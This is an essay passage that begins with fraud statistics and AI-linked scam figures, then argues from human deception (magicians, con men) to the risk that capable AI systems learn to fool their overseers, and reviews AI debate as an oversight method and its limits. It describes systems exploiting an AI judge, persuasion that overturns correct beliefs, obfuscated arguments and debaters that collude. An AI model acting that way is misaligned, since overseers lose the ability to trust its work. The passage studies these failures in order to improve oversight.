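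The choice of date can reverse the apparent trend in fraud. UK Finance, the British banks' trade association, reported a rise in APP fraud claims in 2025, while Frontier Economics found that the fraud had fallen. UK Finance counts a claim when the bank closes it, and many of the investment frauds in its 2025 figures probably took place before the refund rule began. Frontier Economics dates each fraud by the payment. When it used the date of the claim instead and left out investment fraud, it found that the two sets of figures broadly agreed.

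Even a perfect count of a year's fraud losses would not show which defence had worked, because many other things change in the same year. A bank could learn more by holding a random half of the payments its software rates as only slightly suspicious, then comparing fraud losses and complaints between the held payments and the rest.

### The share linked to AI

The FBI linked about 4.3% of the 2025 losses ($893 million) and 2.2% of complaints (22,364) to AI. It counts a complaint as AI-linked if the complaint mentions AI. These shares therefore depend on what victims noticed and chose to mention, and could be too high or too low.

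The figure is probably too low for investment fraud, the largest category. AI-related losses there were $632 million, about 7% of all reported investment fraud losses, but the FBI thinks many victims do not realize how far AI was involved. Gressel's interviews found that workers in scam compounds use ChatGPT routinely, and a victim who reads a well-written text cannot tell who or what wrote it.

The label may also include frauds that did not use AI. A victim of a fake "AI trading" scheme would naturally mention AI in the complaint, even if the scammers had used the word only to attract investors.

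AI impersonation accounts for much less of the reported losses than the Arup case might suggest. Losses in business email compromise complaints that mentioned AI came to $30 million, about 1% of that category's total. Losses from distress scams, in which a cloned voice may imitate a relative in trouble, came to just over $5 million. Victims are more likely to suspect AI behind a fake voice or face than behind a fake text message, so these figures may understate AI use less than the investment fraud figure does.

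The FBI did not publish the AI label for 2023 or 2024, so its figures can't show whether the share is growing. They also can't show how much AI added to the losses, since many of the same scammers would have written to the same people without it.

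## What human deceivers imply about a stronger optimizer

So far, scammers have mainly used AI to carry out schemes that people devised. A much more capable system might devise its own, or might learn to produce whatever its overseers approve. Researchers can test only parts of this directly, so the case for worrying about it rests largely on an inference from what human deceivers have managed:

1. Human judgment has exploits that work repeatedly on different people.
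2. Conjurors and con men found many of them with few trials and poor theories of why they work.
3. A system with more trials, better models of individual people and longer plans would find more.
4. A human judge's approval is therefore weak evidence that such a system's work is good.

The argument requires only that training rewards approval, not that the system wants to deceive anybody. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, expect that when nobody can supply the right answer, training will tend to reward "the answer that sounds plausible to human supervisors". *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) applies the point to AI agents that do safety research, predicting that their mistakes will be "concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch".

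*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) models the human judge as a source of answers that may be wrong. Asking repeatedly averages out random errors but not systematic ones, so Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of AI debate, wants oversight procedures that stay safe despite systematic errors. Wei Dai asked in a comment how anyone would decide what error rate to allow for. Human deceivers' success rates vary too much to settle this. A card force alone works between 18% and 98% of the time, depending on the method and the performer.

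*AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, goes further, claiming that systems with enough capability and incentive "inevitably engage in deceptive behaviors" when outside conditions trigger them. The numbered argument doesn't depend on this claim, and no collection of examples could show that deception is inevitable.

### How well the premises hold

There is little doubt that repeatable exploits exist. The second premise is mostly true of magicians, who often misjudge which part of a trick matters and can't give the thousands of performances needed to compare small variations. It is less true of scam compounds, which could collect that many results in weeks. In either case, the second premise supports the third only if a shortage of trials and theory was what held people back.

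The third premise has some direct support. A program that practised on simulated players could steer real ones, and AI systems out-argued champion debaters, though apparently by supplying more facts faster. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind's alignment team, shows the process more clearly. It describes systems that learned mathematics from an AI judge's scores. The researchers knew the right answers but did not use them in training. When they trained a single system this way, its scores kept rising because it had learned to exploit the judge. Convincing the judge was often easier than solving the problem. Nobody could put a human judge through that many rounds, so a system would have to practise on a model of people. Flaws in that model would limit what the system learned.

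A judge's approval is weaker evidence the harder the task is compared with fooling the judge. Suppose a judge approves 90% of good answers and mistakenly approves 1% of bad ones. A system that can predict the judge's verdicts keeps drafting until it has an answer that will pass, then submits it. If half of its drafts are good, 98.9% of the answers it submits are good. If only one draft in 1,000 is good, it needs about 90 drafts to find one that will pass, and about 92% of the answers it submits are bad. The judge is equally careful in both cases and sees only one plausible answer each time.

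The conclusion is therefore too broad. Approval is still good evidence of quality when good work is easy to produce, or when the judge can check the result directly, as with a short proof. It is weakest for difficult work that is hard to check, which is the work people would most like a stronger system to do.

### Objections to the comparison

The best of the objections seems to be that magicians control the stage, while an overseer need not give an AI system the same control. A magician decides where the audience sits, when the trick begins and whether to repeat it. An overseer can run a system a hundred times on the same task, change the question slightly and read the system's records.

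But overseers' powers help only if they use them. The SEC's examiners could question Madoff under oath but still judged him largely on papers he gave them. A system that writes a program, the tests for it and the summary of the results supplies most of what a busy reviewer sees. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives the example of judges who cannot tell from reading a system's code whether it will run. Researchers could plant errors in work by weaker and stronger AI systems, then give some reviewers only the system's own account and others independent access to the results. If reviewers with independent access caught as many errors in the stronger systems' work as in the weaker systems' work, the objection would largely succeed.

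Con men also choose their victims, which matters a great deal in fraud because most people who receive a scam email ignore it. Nobody picks an overseer for being gullible, and a laboratory could even pick its most suspicious staff. However, anyone who reviews thousands of pieces of work will have blind spots, and training that rewards approval will favour errors that fall in them, even if the system cannot choose its judge. Researchers could test how much protection choosing judges carefully gives by having the same strict judges review work from systems that had practised on them to different degrees. If errors became more frequent or more alike with practice, that would count against the objection.

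Maurer's marks wanted easy money, and many victims of romance-baiting want company. An overseer's job is to doubt, but overseers have wishes too, such as meeting a release date, and people can lose correct beliefs without wanting to give them up. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 to judge factual claims about the disease. In 140 of the sessions, the judge began with the right answer and an AI adviser argued for the wrong one. The judge ended with the right answer in only 49.3% of these sessions.

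Advisers who were right still had an advantage, winning over 74.7% of the judges who had started with the wrong answer. Some initial answers were probably guesses, which are easy to abandon. But even when judges were at least 70% confident at the start, 26.7% of their right answers became wrong after a session with a single adviser. A sharper test would be to pay some judges for accuracy and others for each claim they approve, then measure how many more errors the second group makes.

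Persuasion may also have a ceiling. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted their AI to roughly human speed and length, its lead over coached debaters disappeared, and most of its effect on people's attitudes faded within months. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which studied games where one AI system oversees another, offers further support. In its debate game, systems did not get better at misleading the judge as their general ability rose, but judges got better at judging. However, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that in all four of that study's games, including one about hidden sabotage in computer code, oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

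A limit on how far arguments can move opinions would not limit every kind of error. The French drop fools people without any argument, and a forged bank certificate can fool an auditor whom no argument would persuade. Finding out whether errors level off overall would require measuring how often human judges go wrong on a fixed set of questions as the systems they judge improve. If the error rate levelled off well below the point where human approval becomes useless, overseers could plan around it.

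The last objection is that magicians and con artists may already have found the best exploits over centuries of practice. Card tricks relied on change blindness long before psychologists described it, so practitioners clearly searched well. But people had studied Go for over two thousand years, and programs that learned by playing against themselves still overtook the best players. A Go program, however, gets an exact result from each game with very little computation, which a program learning to deceive people would not. The exploits that machines have found so far look like old ones carried out more precisely. The adversary that timed its rewards, for example, worked much like a monte dealer. Repeated searches against better models of people, followed by trials on real people, would show whether machines keep rediscovering old tricks or find new kinds.

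### Whether a rival can point to the hidden move

In all of this, the judge faces the system alone. AI debate adds an opponent that gains by exposing the system. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a version in which two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most useful true information. One system's gain is the other's loss, but neither has to lie, since both may give the same answer. After enough training, the systems can answer questions without debating.

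The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that whether this is true in a given setting is an empirical question. If it is true, both sides do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can.

The French drop shows how a rival could help. Suppose a second magician stands beside the first and earns money whenever the audience correctly guesses which hand holds the coin. He can say that the coin never left the hand it started in and ask the performer to open that hand, without teaching anyone about sleight of hand. People who would have been fooled now know where to look, and the performer cannot change what they will see there.

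The same method can narrow a claim that nobody could check in full. Alice announces the number of primes below 1,048,576 and gives a count for each half of that range. If her total is false but the two counts add up to it, at least one count must also be false, and Bob identifies a false one. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 20 rounds, they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. Bob cannot win if Alice's original total was right.

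Irving and colleagues prove that a judge with limited time can settle any problem in PSPACE with the help of two perfect debaters. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Without the debaters, the same judge can check answers only to problems in the class called NP, which computer scientists believe is much smaller. The proof assumes that the debaters always find the best move and that the judge never errs on the small final question.

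"AI Safety via Debate" describes an experiment with an imperfect judge, a neural network that had learned to recognize handwritten digits from a few bright pixels. Shown six at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. Then two programs that could see the whole image argued for different digits by taking turns to reveal three pixels each. They couldn't lie about a pixel, only choose which to show. The judge sided with the honest program 88.9% of the time, even though the experimenters counted a loss for that program if any of the nine wrong digits would have beaten it.

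The lying program had to name its digit at the start. Without that rule, the honest program won only 74.4% of the time. Randi's written agreements similarly required people who claimed psychic powers to commit to their claims in advance.

The successful lies also clustered more than the judge's ordinary mistakes, which were fairly scattered. The liar won mostly by passing off other digits as an 8 or a 9. It could not pick a more gullible judge, so the search found the confusions this one was prone to. Irving and colleagues think the rules were partly to blame, because players could reveal only bright pixels. If dark pixels had been allowed, an honest player could have disproved an 8 by showing a dark spot where an 8 would have a stroke.

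### When the judge still cannot see

The second magician cannot help the audience if the performer may keep his hands closed. If the second magician says the coin is in the left hand and the performer says it is in the right, the audience can judge them only by their manner. Irving and colleagues give a similar example, a coin flip that nobody reveals, and conclude that debate works only if the evidence shown cannot itself be a lie.

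Harry Markopolos was in effect an honest rival to Madoff. If the two had debated, the examiners would still have had to call the depository. But the debate could have shown them that this was the call to make, which is valuable when there are many things an examiner might check.

A judge also has to know that the two sides really oppose each other. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* notes that the simple form of debate assumes both sides will argue in earnest. In the big con, the roper and the inside man staged their quarrel as part of the swindle. Two copies of one AI system might share a blind spot, or they might go easy on each other if the scoring ever rewarded it.

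### Flaws that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people in both roles, mostly on physics questions, and found several dishonest tactics that new rules could counter. Dishonest debaters made ambiguous statements and later chose the meaning that suited them, as in the magician's choice. With an AI debater, the remedy is to save a copy when it makes a statement. The opponent can later question the copy, which can't tailor its answer to anything said after it was saved. Dishonest debaters also made claims that were each true but misleading together. The rules therefore let the opponent challenge the step from the claims to the conclusion, which ordinary fact-checking doesn't test.

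Researchers studying debate as a way to supervise AI found no remedy for *obfuscated arguments*. These are long arguments for a false conclusion, where a few steps are wrong but neither debater knows which. A magician doing a coin trick knows when the coin drops, so another magician can tell the audience where to look. Faced with an obfuscated argument, the honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere.

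Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known not to be prime, although nobody is known to have found its factors. The honest debater argues that it must have factors because it fails a reliable test for primes. The dishonest debater argues that it has none because it has none below a certain number *X* and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't say which. If he could do so for every *X*, he could narrow the range until he found a factor. His opponent likewise says that the proof of the test's reliability must contain an error, but can't say where.

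In this example, the honest side might still persuade a judge that finding factors is much harder than checking the proof. In the physics debates, the honest side had no comparable defence. Barnes and Christiano could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied, and they saw no reliable difference between these and honest arguments, which were also often long and fragile. Two honest arguments had reached about 30 steps with less than half of each laid out.

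Checking a sample of the steps hardly helps. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is false and the judge can examine only 20, the judge will miss the false step 98% of the time. Since a sound argument always passes, a judge who began with even odds should be only about 50.5% confident in an argument that passes.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes rules under which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw in an argument. One debater, the prover, breaks the problem into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, states how likely each claim is to be true. The prover then picks a claim whose estimate it considers wrong, and the debate continues on that claim. Suppose one claim in 100 is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator rates every claim at 99%, and the prover can't pick out an estimate to attack. But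 100 independent claims at 99% each have only a 37% chance of all being true, so the argument no longer supports its conclusion.

The guarantee assumes that an honest prover can find a stable argument, one that small errors in the estimates would not overturn. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no argument that is short or robust enough for debaters to verify. An expert may rightly trust an intuition trained on thousands of cases but be unable to break it into steps that a layperson could check. The new rules could keep a judge from accepting a bad argument in such cases, but they might also lead the judge to reject good advice.

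Evidence from a common source is another problem. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a post with the same title as the 2026 paper, warns that debate and similar methods have no good way to combine correlated evidence. Ten studies by copies of one AI system may all contain the same mistake, and a judge who counts them as ten independent results is like the mark surrounded by calm customers.

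### Debates before human judges

Two recent experiments measured whether debate helps people with mistaken beliefs. Rahman and colleagues, whose single advisers talked many judges out of correct answers, also ran 448 sessions in which GPT-4o argued both sides and judges could question the debaters over three rounds. In another 448 sessions, single advisers argued for the truth half of the time.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) divided 507 people among five procedures and asked them about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half began with a false general belief about their topic. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for an assigned statement in three short turns. Some participants then discussed the question in groups. In both experiments,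 judges chose between two answers, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Experiment and procedure | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues: debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues: single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues: debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues: single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues: group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

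Debate improved accuracy in both experiments, but a single adviser did not. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of single-adviser sessions. For the sceptical judges, debate's advantage was small enough that it could be due to chance.

The comparison in the later experiment is less secure. The judges who saw a debate started well below those who had a single adviser, which left them more room to improve. Judging from the percentages, the groups appear to have had only 92 and 80 people, so chance could explain the gap between their final scores. The best result, the weighted vote, comes from regrouping judgments that Carro and colleagues had already collected. Discussing the question in groups after the debate added nothing.

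These gains would make a poor safeguard by themselves, because judges were still wrong in at least three cases out of ten. Confidence helped identify the better judgments. In Carro and colleagues' pooled results, answers given with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, but only 27.6% of answers reached that level of confidence.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias* (2026), reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight methods had seemed to succeed. They found that the human judges probably owed some of their success to knowledge that the AI models lacked, and such knowledge becomes rarer as models improve.

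Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI system gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. AI judges may be more useful in training. In Google DeepMind's mathematics experiment, systems that trained by debating each other exploited the judge less than those that trained alone.

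Neither experiment with people tested a debater that had practised on human judges, and the researchers assigned the sides in both. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results therefore concern average cases, not the worst ones. A stronger test would let the dishonest side choose which falsehood to defend, as the digit experiment did, where the program settled on 8s and 9s.
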